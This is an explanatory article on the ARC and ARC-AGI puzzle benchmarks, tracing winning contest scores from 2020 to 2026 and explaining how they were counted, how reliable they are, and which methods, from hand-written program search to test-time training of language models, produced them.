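# Winning scores in the ARC reasoning competitions, 2020–2025

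## What the ARC contests measure and how a score is counted

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test whether a machine can work out a rule it has not seen before. The winning score in the public contests on these puzzles rose from 20.6% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024. A harder set replaced them in 2025, and the winners scored 24.03% on it that year and 91.25% in 2026.

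The organisers now call the original puzzles ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ones ARC-AGI-2. Their technical reports give the scores up to 2025. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) covers the contests on ARC-AGI-1, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) covers the first contest on ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on the results that the organisers released on 4 December. The scores of 53.5% and 24.03% are for different puzzles, so the lower one does not represent a decline. How far any two scores can be compared depends on the hidden puzzles used, the rules of entry and how the organisers count a partly solved puzzle.

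### The puzzles

A puzzle, or task, consists of a few example pairs and one or more test inputs. Each example pair shows an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver must produce the output for every test input. In the invented task below, the digits stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell.

```
Example pair 1         Example pair 2         Test input
0 0 0     0 0 0        4 0 0     4 4 4        0 0 0 0 0
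0 2 0  →  2 2 2        0 0 0  →  0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0     0 0 0        0 0 0     0 0 0        7 0 0 0 0
```

The first pair alone fits the rule "colour the middle row". The second pair rules that out and suggests that a coloured cell fills its own row, which would make the bottom row of the answer 7 7 7 7 7. But both pairs also fit a rule in which the colour spreads at most two cells to either side. The two rules give the same result on a grid three columns wide, but on the five-column test grid the spreading rule gives 7 7 7 0 0. Most people would probably choose the full row without noticing the alternative. A program needs a bias toward the full row, either written in by its author or learned from other tasks.

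ARC tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, with a median of three example pairs. Their rules draw on ideas that small children already have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and require no language or factual knowledge. Every task follows a different rule, so an entrant cannot prepare for a particular one. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill rather than how well it performs one it has practised.

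An answer earns credit only if the whole grid is right, so one wrong cell among the 900 of a full-sized grid means no credit for that answer. *Solving a Kaggle competition*, an account by an entrant in the 2020 contest, gives the rule as "all pixels must match". The 2020 contest kept ARC's original rule of three attempts at each test input, while the contests since 2024 allow two. The 2020 score was therefore counted under a slightly more generous rule than the later ones.

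### The public and hidden sets

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks. The 400 public training tasks are fairly easy. Researchers test their own systems on the public evaluation set, which has 400 harder tasks. Every official contest score from 2020 to 2024 comes from the private evaluation set of 100 tasks. In mid-2024, the organisers added a semi-private evaluation set of another 100 tasks to score commercial models. They have not published these tasks, but the companies' servers receive them during testing, so they could leak. ARC-AGI-2 has public tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private tasks.

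A score on one set is a poor guide to a score on another, partly because developers can study the public tasks and partly because the sets of ARC-AGI-1 differ in difficulty. The ARChitects won in 2024 with a model that trained further on each puzzle as it solved it. Their system solved 72.5 of 100 tasks from the public evaluation set but 53.5% of the private set. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 56.0% on the semi-private set. Comparing one system's public score with another's private score could therefore make one system seem better when it was only tested on easier tasks.

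For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers tried to make the public, semi-private and private sets equally difficult. They tested candidate tasks on people, then divided them so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. The sets may still differ in difficulty for machines, and anyone can still study the public tasks.

Scores differ far more between the two tests than between the sets within either one. The ARChitects' 2024 system scored 56.0% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 but 2.5% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The score of the 2020 winner, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations, fell from 17.0% to 1.6%. Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise. Compared with these early results, 24.03% was a considerable advance.

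### How people do

Two people tried the original 100 private tasks. One scored 97% and the other 98%, and between them they solved every task. Their scores show that the puzzles are solvable, but are little evidence of how the average person would do. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the human comparisons, notes that the organisers published nothing further about the two testers. It also cites an independent study of 1,729 online workers, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation set. The private set, which decided the contests, is generally harder, so the same workers would presumably have scored lower on it. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 could therefore mean a score near 100% or one around 60%, depending on whether the comparison is with the two testers or the online workers.

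There is better evidence that people can solve ARC-AGI-2 tasks. In sessions between November 2024 and May 2025, the organisers paid 407 participants to work through candidate tasks, with a $5 bonus for each one they solved. They kept a task for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it, so people can solve every task in those sets, though no participant solved all of them. Across the study, 66% of attempts at a test grid succeeded. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the successor test, reports that people take longer on ARC-AGI-2 tasks, with an average of about 5 minutes compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1, although the earlier human study had measured an average of 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2.

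### The rules of entry

The first contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, with $20,000 in prizes. Entrants submitted code, which Kaggle ran under a time limit on tasks the entrants could not see. Chollet and Lab42, a non-profit laboratory in Davos, collaborated on two more contests, called ARCathons, in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. The ARC Prize Foundation has run the contest on Kaggle every year since 2024, with much larger prizes and the following terms.

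| Contest | Tasks behind the final score | Computing allowed per entry | Grand Prize | Publication of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 private, ARC-AGI-1 | one P100 GPU for 12 hours, about $10 | $600,000 for reaching 85% | required for any prize |
| 2025 | 120 private, ARC-AGI-2 | four L4 GPUs, about $50 | $700,000 for reaching 85% | required before the final score |
| 2026 | 120 private, ARC-AGI-2 | four L4 GPUs for 12 hours | to the top score, with 85% as the target | required for any prize |

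ARC Prize's competition page gives the 2025 terms. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the 2026 entries and gives that year's hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page describes the change in the Grand Prize and explains that 2026 was the last year for an official Kaggle contest on this test.

Entries have no internet access while they run, so they must fit on the hardware provided and cannot use the large commercial models, which work only through their owners' servers. ARC Prize ranks commercial models on separate leaderboards with looser limits. In 2024, an entry on those leaderboards could spend up to $10,000 on model access, about a thousand times the value of the computing used by a Kaggle entry.

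The dollar figures in the table give a rough cost per task. A run in 2025 had to cover the semi-private and private tasks together, 240 in all, so $50 comes to about 21 cents a task. Chollet and colleagues report $0.20 for the winning entry. The same division for 2024 gives about 10 cents. The dollar figure rose fivefold between the two contests, but ARC Prize described the 2025 hardware allowance as double that of 2024, so the two valuations evidently rest on different prices.

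Two top scores are cited for 2024 because teams had to publish their code to win. MindsAI had the highest score on the private set, 55.5%, but chose not to release its solution, so the ARChitects won with 53.5%. In 2025 ARC Prize tightened the rule by requiring teams to publish before they learned their official result.

### From solved grids to a percentage

The published scores fit a rule in which each task earns the share of its test grids that the system gets right, and the score is the average over all tasks. A system can earn a fraction of a task because some tasks have several test inputs. Among the candidate tasks in the human study for ARC-AGI-2, 68% had one test grid to fill in, 29% had two, 3% had three and a handful had four. Under this rule, a system that solves 53 complete tasks and half of another out of 100 scores 53.5%. The 2025 score of 24.03% on 120 tasks matches 28 complete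 tasks, half of a task with two grids and a third of a task with three, which add up to 28⅚ tasks. The 2026 score of 91.25% corresponds to 109½ tasks.

The alternative, counting all test grids in one pool, does not fit the 2025 results. At the mix just described, 120 tasks would contain roughly 160 test grids, each worth about 0.6 of a percentage point. But the fourth and fifth places scored 6.67% and 6.53%, a gap of only 0.14 points, which is a sixth of a task (the difference between 8 tasks and 7⅚).

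The 2020 winning score, 20.6%, seems to have been counted differently. If each of the 100 hidden tasks had counted equally, with partial credit in halves or thirds, the score could have been 20.5% or 20.7% but was unlikely to be 20.6%. Counting all the test grids together gives 20.6% if the tasks contained 102 grids and 21 were solved correctly. The number 102 is inferred, but two later high scores on the same tasks, 31.4% and 34.3%, also match whole numbers out of 102 (32 and 35). An entrant's retrospective, Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, credits the winner with 21 solved tasks, which would explain why some accounts give the result as 21%.

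All of this shifts a score by less than a point. Chance matters much more, because the hidden tasks are a small sample of the puzzles that someone could have written in the same style, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a system solves a proportion *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is approximately √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is 5.0 percentage points for 53.5% on 100 tasks and 3.9 points for 24.03% on 120 tasks. Two standard errors either way gives a range of about 44% to 63% for the first score and 16% to 32% for the second. The rises from 20.6% to 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 24.03% to 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 are far too large to be due to this kind of chance.

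Close finishes are harder to judge. MindsAI and the ARChitects were two points apart in 2024. If they had worked on separate samples of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference would have been about seven points. But they worked on the same 100 tasks, and any task that both solved or both failed adds nothing to the gap. If, for example, only six tasks were solved by one team alone and four by the other alone, the standard error would fall to about three points. That is still too large to settle which team was better, but a comparison on shared tasks can be considerably more precise than the error on each score suggests.

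### Repeated scoring on the same tasks

The standard error assumes that entrants know nothing about the hidden tasks. By 2024 this was doubtful, since the same 100 private tasks had been used in all four contests on ARC-AGI-1. In the 2020 contest they also determined the live leaderboard, and no other tasks were held back for the final ranking. Entrants could learn about the tasks from their scores without seeing them. The Weights & Biases retrospective describes how someone who added an operation to a program and saw no change in the score would tend to remove it to save running time. Repeating this often enough fits the program to those 100 tasks. In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues estimated that entrants had received on the order of 10,000 scores on these tasks over the years. The true number may be higher, since the 2024 contest alone received 17,789 entries,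 though some of these may have failed to produce a score. During that contest the organisers cut the daily limit from five submissions to three, which ARC Prize's *community newsletter 2* describes as a measure against overfitting.

It is uncertain how much the reuse inflated the winning scores. The semi-private tasks offer a partial check because they played no part in the Kaggle rankings of those years. The 2020 winner scored 17.0% on the semi-private tasks and 20.6% on the private set, while the ARChitects scored 56.0% and 53.5%. The differences are in opposite directions, and both are within sampling error. Large inflation would probably have made scores noticeably lower on the semi-private tasks, unless those tasks are easier. That remains possible, because the organisers themselves have raised concerns about uneven difficulty.

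With ARC-AGI-2, the organisers used separate sets of hidden tasks for the leaderboard and the final scores. During the 2025 contest, the leaderboard showed scores on 120 semi-private tasks. After the contest closed, the organisers gave each team one final score on 120 private tasks, which decided the prizes. Entrants could still adjust their systems to the leaderboard, and with 15,154 entries they had ample opportunity, but what they learned about the quirks of the semi-private tasks was of little use on the private ones.

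## The 2020 Kaggle contest and the ARCathons: search over hand-written operations

The first contest ran for three months and closed on 28 May 2020. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", won with 20.6%. This narrowly exceeded the expectations of the organisers, who, according to Weights & Biases, were confident that nobody would solve even 20 of the 100 hidden tasks. Wind's program, published under the name top-quarks, searched through hand-written grid operations and used no machine learning.

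### How the winning program worked

The hand-written operations make up a domain-specific language (DSL), a small set of functions from which the program builds candidate rules. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) lists 42 functions, or 142 counting every variant. The function that erases a colour, for instance, has ten variants, one for each colour. Every function takes one grid and returns one grid, which may be cropped, recoloured or filled in. Wind built the language by solving ARC tasks by hand, including 100 from the harder public evaluation set.

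Before searching, the program converts the task's colours to a standard form and guesses the size of the output grid. It then applies each operation to all the input grids at once, including the test input, and stores the resulting grids as a "piece". It applies the operations again to the stored pieces, building chains of up to four operations. When two chains produce the same grids, the program stores those grids only once. A piece that matches every example output is a candidate solution, and it already contains an answer for the test input.

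The invented task below needs two steps.

```
Example pair 1          Example pair 2          Test input
0 0 0     3 0 3 0       6 6 0     6 6 6 6       0 0 8
0 3 0  →  3 3 3 3       0 6 0  →  0 6 0 6       0 8 8
0 3 3                   0 0 0                   0 0 0
```

Suppose the language has only three operations: "crop" trims the empty border, "flip" swaps left and right, and "double" puts a second copy of the grid to the right of the first. No single operation gives the right outputs, so the search tries the nine chains of two. Four of these are redundant because cropping twice is the same as cropping once, flipping twice restores the input, and a flip gives the same result before or after either of the other operations. Of the remaining five, only "crop, then double" reproduces both outputs. Doubling before cropping fails because an empty column remains between the two copies. On the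 test input, the correct chain gives 0 8 0 8 above 8 8 8 8.

Three operations can form 81 different chains of four steps, while 142 operations can form about 407 million. With 142 operations, each further step multiplies the number of chains by 142. The times below assume, for illustration, a computer that checks a million chains per second.

| Steps | Possible chains | Time for one task |
|---|---|---|
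| 2 | 20,164 | 0.02 seconds |
| 3 | 2.9 million | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 407 million | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 58 billion | 16 hours |
| 6 | 8.2 trillion | 95 days |

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee put the number of stored pieces at up to 10 million after duplicates are removed, about a fortieth of the possible four-step chains. But one more step would multiply the number of chains by more than forty. *MADIL* (2025), which describes a rival solver that favours short explanations, puts the limit of existing brute-force searches at a depth of three or four. That solver's correct solutions averaged 15.2 elements, and only four of them had four elements or fewer. Elements include values and patterns as well as operations, so they are not equivalent to Wind's steps, but the counts suggest that many rules are too long for brute-force search to find.

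Restricting operations to a single grid also keeps Wind's search manageable. An operation that combined two grids could apply to any pair of stored pieces, and the 20,164 two-step chains alone would give about 400 million ordered pairs. But many ARC rules combine grids. If a rule keeps the outline of a shape and fills its inside with blue, one piece may contain the outline and another the filling. Wind therefore added a "greedy stacker", which runs after the search if no piece fits on its own. It takes a random selection of the examples, finds the pieces that best match the cells not yet matched, and lays them over one another, treating empty cells as transparent. At each stage it tries to leave as few wrong cells as possible.

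Finally, the program ranks its candidates by simplicity and submits the top three, the number of attempts that the 2020 rules allowed.

When Bober-Irizar and Banerjee reran the code on the public tasks, it solved 209 of the 400 training tasks and 160 (40%) of the 400 evaluation tasks. The evaluation score is almost double the official score on the private set. They suggest that Wind's work on 100 of those evaluation tasks could partly explain the high result. *MADIL* reports that the same program solved 117 evaluation tasks, using a stricter count that also lowers the total for the paper's own solver.

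### What the other entries showed

Most of the leading entries used similar methods. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which tested the top two programs on a new set of puzzles, describes both as searches over a fixed, hand-written set of grid operations. According to *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022), the runner-up added a preprocessing stage, and several other high-ranking entrants took much the same approach. The entrants independently wrote much the same operations, which cut out parts of a grid, recoloured them, checked for symmetry, and moved or copied objects.

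A good set of hand-written operations was of limited use without fast code. The entrant who wrote the Weights & Biases retrospective built a DSL with a simple search in Python, and it solved only one hidden task. Wind spent time optimising a search in C++ that could use several processor cores. *Formal Fields* (2020), an account by another entrant, adds that Wind tried to guess what ideas the unseen tasks might contain. It describes all the other submissions as ensembles of "whatever worked", built up as teams merged and pooled their solutions. That description is probably too sweeping, because many of the leading entries used program search.

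Chollet and colleagues report that no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. Simpler machine learning had some success on a narrow type of task. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee report that one entrant's decision trees, which predicted where to crop a grid, solved 7% of the private set.

Chollet and colleagues also found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one entry. This figure combines the results of all entries, so it can be much higher than any single entry's score. The 2020 winner solved less than half as many.

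The organisers took the 49% as a sign that much of the test was vulnerable to brute force. This seems right, since nearly all the successful programs relied on search and hand-written operations. Some of the 49% may also be due to luck or leaderboard feedback, since 914 teams could each submit three times a day.

Turning such a union into a real score is difficult, because a combined system must decide which program to trust on each task and has only a few attempts. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tried this on the public tasks by combining Wind's program with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and a solver that uses a neural network to guide its search. The combination solved 161 evaluation tasks, only one more than Wind's program alone, though it gained 19 on the easier training tasks. Even so, Chollet and colleagues report that brute-force search later reached 40% on ARC-AGI-1, so the 2020 winner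 was well short of what the approach could achieve. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) notes that when the organisers built ARC-AGI-2, they removed or redesigned tasks that were too vulnerable to brute-force search.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* quotes Wind as writing, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI." One of the runners-up said none of the 914 teams had found a satisfying solution based on AI.

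### The ARCathons of 2022 and 2023

There was no contest in 2021. The first ARCathon was held in 2022, and 118 teams from 47 countries took part, according to ARC Prize. Michael Hodel won, but ARC Prize's history doesn't list his score. Program search was still competitive that year. James Ainooson, who studied search-based program synthesis at Vanderbilt University, tied for fourth place, according to the university.

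Hodel later developed a DSL that ARC Prize ranks among the strongest for these puzzles. Agemo's *Summer of ARC-AGI Part 1* gives its size as 160 operations. Hodel wanted a small number of general operations, each useful for many tasks, that could together express a solution to any ARC task. As a demonstration, Hodel wrote programs by hand that solve the training tasks, showing that a modest set of operations can describe a wide range of ARC rules. But Santilli, in *github.com/michaelhodel/arc-dsl*, points out that the published code appears to include no method for finding such programs automatically.

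The second ARCathon attracted more than 265 teams from 65 countries and ended in a tie at 30%. The winners were Team SM (Somayyeh Gholami and Mehran Kazeminia) and Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, which used a neural network. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), a paper by MindsAI, says that further training on the test puzzles and voting across altered versions of each puzzle helped the team win. ARC Prize does not describe Team SM's method.

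### The records before the 2024 contest

ARC Prize's chart of record scores on the private set shows 20.6%, 28.5%, 31.4%, 34.3% and 55.5%. The first is Wind's winning score and the last is MindsAI's top score in 2024. The other three are harder to trace because none matches a published winning score.

| Record | Date | Team and method | Contest winner's score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.5% | after the 2020 contest | unclear | unclear |
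| 31.4% | before the 2024 contest | unclear; possibly a 2023 ARCathon winner | possibly, if 30% is the same result counted differently |
| 34.3% | before the 2024 contest | probably MindsAI, with a neural network | no |

The 28.5% score could be from Hodel's 2022 win, but the only evidence is its place in the sequence. The evidence for 34.3% is a little better. ARC Prize announced 39% as the first new record in its *Community Newsletter 1*, sent soon after the 2024 contest opened, so 34.3% must be older. It is also higher than the 30% that won the 2023 ARCathon, so it was presumably set between the two contests. MindsAI is the most likely holder because Cole had shared first place in 2023 and achieved the 39% with Mohammed Osman and Hodel.

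Chollet and colleagues give the record before the 2024 contest as 33% in their text, but their chart shows 34.3%, which others round to 34%. The two figures could be the same result, counted by complete tasks and by test grids. If the private set has 102 test grids, 34.3% is 35 grids, which could make up only 33 complete tasks. Likewise, the 32 grids behind 31.4% could make up 30 tasks, the winning score of the 2023 ARCathon. Only the arithmetic supports this explanation, and 33% may be an older or less careful figure.

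### Whether progress stalled

The record rose by about 14 points in the four years after Wind's win, then by 21 points during the 2024 contest. Chollet and colleagues see the slow period as a sign that progress towards general intelligence stalled from 2020 to early 2024.

Results outside the contests give this reading some support. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee gave language models three attempts at each of the 400 harder public tasks. An early GPT-3 model solved 2, GPT-3.5 solved 13 and GPT-4 solved 32, still only a fifth as many as Wind's program. Prizes and contest hardware cannot explain GPT-4's lower score. However, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee neither trained the models on ARC tasks nor asked them to reason step by step, and expected that both might help.

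The contest record is weaker evidence, because few people were trying to beat it. Prizes were small until 2024, when more than $1 million was on offer. The number of teams fell from 914 in 2020 to 118 in 2022, and ARC Prize has called the benchmark "fairly obscure". Within 11 days of the larger prize being announced, 183 teams joined. By the end of August, four teams had passed 30%, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 6* (2024), whereas two had reached that level in the 2023 ARCathon. Money and publicity probably explain part of this, although new methods were also spreading. Money and publicity are less likely to explain the 39%, because an experienced group reached it so soon after the launch that much of the work must have come earlier.

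Hardware limits affected the two methods differently. A computer ten times as fast would not have let program search add even one more step, so better hardware alone would have gained little. The rules restricted language models more, because they excluded the large commercial systems. Judging by GPT-4's results on the public tasks, however, those systems would not have raised the record in 2023 without better ways of using them.

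The top score also doesn't reflect how much the methods changed. In 2020 the best deep-learning entry scored no more than 1%, and three years later a team using a neural network shared first place with a score of 30%. The top score rose by only about ten points over the same period because hand-written search had started so far ahead. Most of the rapid progress in neural methods during this supposed stall therefore took place below the record.

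## The 2024 ARC Prize: models trained on each puzzle as they solve it

Chollet and Mike Knoop, then head of AI at the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize on 11 June 2024, with $1 million of Knoop's own money behind it. An update that ARC Prize (2024) posted the next day counted 30 teams on the leaderboard and a top score of 18%. By the end, 1,430 teams had entered. None came near the 85% needed for the Grand Prize, but all five prizewinners beat the earlier record of 34.3%. ARC Prize (2024) announced these results:

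| Place | Team | Score (private evaluation set) | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| 2 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| 3 | alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| 4 | William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| 5 | PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

MindsAI scored 55.5% but won no prize because it kept its code private. The requirement that winners publish their code had been public since the first day. First place paid only $25,000, which may have been worth less to the team than keeping its method private. ARC Prize later acknowledged that its incentives did not suit well-funded start-ups.

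The team later described its method in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, which gives its best private score as 58%. The paper attributes this score to a version with more optimisation and longer training on ARC puzzles. Its only cited source is ARC Prize's website, which lists 55.5%. Counting test grids instead of tasks cannot explain the gap. If the private set has 102 test grids, as the 2020 scores suggest, then 55.5 tasks contain at most 57 grids, or 55.9%. The 58% may come from a run after the contest, but only the 55.5% is officially recorded.

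### Training on a puzzle's own examples

MindsAI and the ARChitects both used test-time training, in which the program adjusts a language model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) for each puzzle before answering. Normally, the weights stay fixed after training, even while the model reads the example pairs and writes an answer.

MindsAI was already doing this in 2023, when an early version shared first place in the ARCathon. The team started from LongT5, a language model that can read long inputs, and trained it on large collections of artificial puzzles, along with ordinary text and computer code. For each hidden task, the program then went through these steps:

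1. Remove one example pair from the task and use its input as a practice test. The other pairs remain as examples, and the output of the removed pair is the correct answer.
2. Make altered copies of this practice puzzle by rotating or reflecting all its grids, swapping colours and reordering the examples.
3. Train the model briefly on the copies.
4. Rotate or reflect the original task in several ways, and have the newly trained model predict an output for each version.
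5. Undo the rotation or reflection on each prediction, and submit the two grids that occur most often.

A puzzle with three example pairs can yield up to 174 million practice copies. Any one of the pairs can be removed, and the other two can come in either order. There are also eight rotations and reflections, and 3,628,800 ways to relabel the ten colours. Because the copies all derive from the same three pairs, they add no evidence about the rule and cannot settle a real ambiguity between two rules. But they give the model practice in applying a rule exactly, which matters because one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

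Voting helps because each puzzle has only one correct grid but many possible wrong ones, so the errors a model makes on different versions of a puzzle seldom match.

### The ARChitects' system

Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, who won as the ARChitects, describe their approach in *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025). They used NeMo-Minitron-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, and cut its vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens (the units a language model reads and writes) to 64. Each grid cell then took exactly one token, and the model could no longer combine neighbouring digits into one token.

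For extra training data they used RE-ARC, Michael Hodel's program for generating new examples of the 400 public training tasks. They avoided collections of newly invented tasks because some might resemble the evaluation tasks and make the evaluation easier than Chollet intended. The initial training took 98 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Test-time training then took an average of 51 seconds per task on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU.

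The system next collects candidate answers. The model writes a grid one cell at a time and assigns a probability to each colour the next cell could have. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen colours gives the probability of the whole grid. The ARChitects' program follows every possible continuation until the product so far falls below 9%, then backs up and tries another. Always taking the most likely colour would produce only one answer, which one early mistake could ruin.

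The probabilities of all complete answers add up to 1, so at most 11 can pass this threshold in each version of the puzzle. For a full-sized grid of 900 cells, the model must give the chosen colours an average probability of about 99.7% to stay above the threshold. The program repeats the search on 16 copies of the task, made by rotating, reflecting and recolouring it.

Over the 400 public evaluation tasks, this produced an average of 9.3 different candidates per task, and the right answer was among them 76.0% of the time.

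The last step is to choose two candidates to submit. The same model rates every candidate in 16 new views, and the program multiplies the ratings. The invented figures below show how this differs from averaging them.

| Candidate | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.021 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.027 |

A has the higher mean, but B has the higher product because A looks very unlikely in the third view. A correct answer should remain plausible however the puzzle is turned, while a wrong one may look plausible only in a view where the model had to choose the first cells before working out the rest.

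Franzen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the product. They take the geometric mean of the ratings and rescale it so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. They prove that the result is at least as close to the true distribution as a randomly picked view is on average, and that the advantage grows as the views disagree more. In the example, the geometric means are 0.276 for A and 0.300 for B, which rescale to 0.48 and 0.52 if no other answer is plausible in every view. The proof does not guarantee a correct choice, since all the views may share the same mistake. With the same candidates, the product solved 71.6% of the public tasks, while averaging the ratings solved 66.6%.

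### What produced the jump

Franzen and colleagues also measured how the score on the public tasks rose as they added each part of the system, for their main model and for a smaller one with 3 billion weights.

| Parts in use | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| Test-time training added | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| Answers from 16 views added | 52.9% | 62.5% |
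| Product rule added | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Search for candidates added | 61.4% | 71.6% |

Test-time training accounts for about half of the larger model's total gain, and the smaller model with this training easily beat the larger one without it. Each part's share of the gain depends on the order in which the team added the parts. The final scores are much higher than the 53.5% on the private set, whose tasks are harder.

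MindsAI's results on the private set support the same conclusion. Its main model scored 5% without any of these techniques, 13% with altered copies and voting, and 39% once the team added test-time training. These runs took no more than two hours on a P100 GPU, so the 39% was not due to the longer running time allowed in 2024.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, examined what makes the training work. On 80 public tasks, the training raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion weights about sixfold. Without the rotated and recoloured copies, the model solved fewer than half as many tasks. It solved 38% fewer when trained on single pairs rather than on practice puzzles with examples, and 24% fewer when it used one set of adjusted weights for all the tasks instead of a separate set for each.

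Chollet and colleagues say models that predict grids directly score at most 11% without test-time training. That limit is slightly too low, since one MindsAI model scored 13% this way and a larger one reached 18% with voting alone, which is still only a third of the winning score.

That larger model also shows how much the earlier training matters. It had seen only about a tenth of the team's training data, and test-time training raised its score from 18% to just 26%. The smaller, fully trained model went from 13% to 39%. Test-time training seems to work best on a model that has already practised many similar puzzles. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns from three examples, and one could object that such a model succeeds because it has already met most of the underlying ideas. MindsAI answers that the earlier training teaches general habits, such as preferring simple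 rules and checking them against every example, rather than memorised solutions. The ARChitects trained only on variations of the public training tasks, so their result is less open to the objection.

### Writing programs and predicting grids

Both leading systems used transduction, predicting the output grid directly. The alternative is induction, in which the model writes a program, checks it against the example pairs and runs it on the test input. MindsAI also tried induction, but it did less well in early trials.

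Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared induction and transduction under equal conditions in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They wrote programs for 100 of the training tasks by hand and had language models recombine them into 100,000 new puzzles. They then trained two copies of the same 8-billion-weight model on these puzzles, one to write Python programs (induction) and the other to predict grids (transduction). On the public evaluation tasks, induction solved 18.8% and transduction solved 15.3%. A combined system that used transduction only when no program fitted the examples solved 26.5%.

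These figures imply that both models solved at most 7.5% of the tasks, so each failed on at least half of the tasks the other solved. Li and colleagues trained many models from different random starting points and found that models of the same type tended to solve the same tasks, while models of different types did not, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the result. Induction did better on exact calculation and on rules with several parts, while transduction did better on looser visual patterns.

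Unlike a predicted grid, a program can also be checked against the puzzle's examples, though about 9% of the programs that fitted all of them still gave a wrong answer on the test input. With more data and test-time training for the transduction model, the combined system later reached 56.75% on the public tasks.

According to Chollet and colleagues, alijs tied the runner-up at 40% using an older method, brute-force program search. The program therefore reached about three-quarters of the ARChitects' score without test-time training. Repeated scoring on the same 100 tasks may have helped alijs choose operations, though other entrants had the same opportunity. The result weakens the case that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 requires learning, at least for scores up to 40%. Only MindsAI and the ARChitects scored clearly higher, and both used test-time training.

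The entries also had different strengths. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a large ensemble of the Kaggle solutions scored 81% on the private set, far above any single entry and close to the Grand Prize target.

### Results with more computing power

ARC Prize tested commercial models separately, on the semi-private set and with a much higher spending limit. The ARChitects' score on the same tasks allows a direct comparison.

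| System | Method | Score (semi-private set) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, preview version | 1,024 attempts per task, over the spending limit | 87.5% |
| OpenAI o3, preview version | 6 attempts per task | 75.7% |
| The ARChitects | test-time training, within contest limits | 56.0% |
| Jeremy Berman | programs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.6% |
| MIT and Cornell teams | test-time training and induction | 47.5% |
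| Ryan Greenblatt | programs written by GPT-4o | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | direct answer | 14% |
| GPT-4o | direct answer | 5% |

About a week after the launch, Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, announced that Greenblatt had scored 51% on the ARC test set, against a previous record of 34%. Melanie Mitchell explains in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the record was for the private set, whereas Greenblatt had used 100 tasks from the easier public evaluation set.

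Greenblatt's method did about as well on unseen tasks as on public ones. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives verified scores of 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private set. The drop from about 50% to 42% on public tasks may be partly chance, because the first figure came from only 100 tasks, and partly because the original test allowed three answers per puzzle rather than two. The claim of a new record was wrong as stated, but 43% was a strong result in June 2024, when MindsAI led the contest with 39%.

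For each task, GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs. Greenblatt's system picked the 12 most promising, had the model revise them into another 3,000, and chose the answer by a vote among the programs that reproduced the examples. Mitchell objected that so much search went against the spirit of the test, because someone who is good at abstraction needs to search less.

Berman's system searched more selectively. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it had Claude write programs, kept those whose outputs came closest to the examples and asked for variations on them, generating up to 500 programs per task. This raised Claude's score from 14% to 53.6%. The ARChitects still scored slightly higher on the same tasks, with a far smaller model and within the contest's limits.

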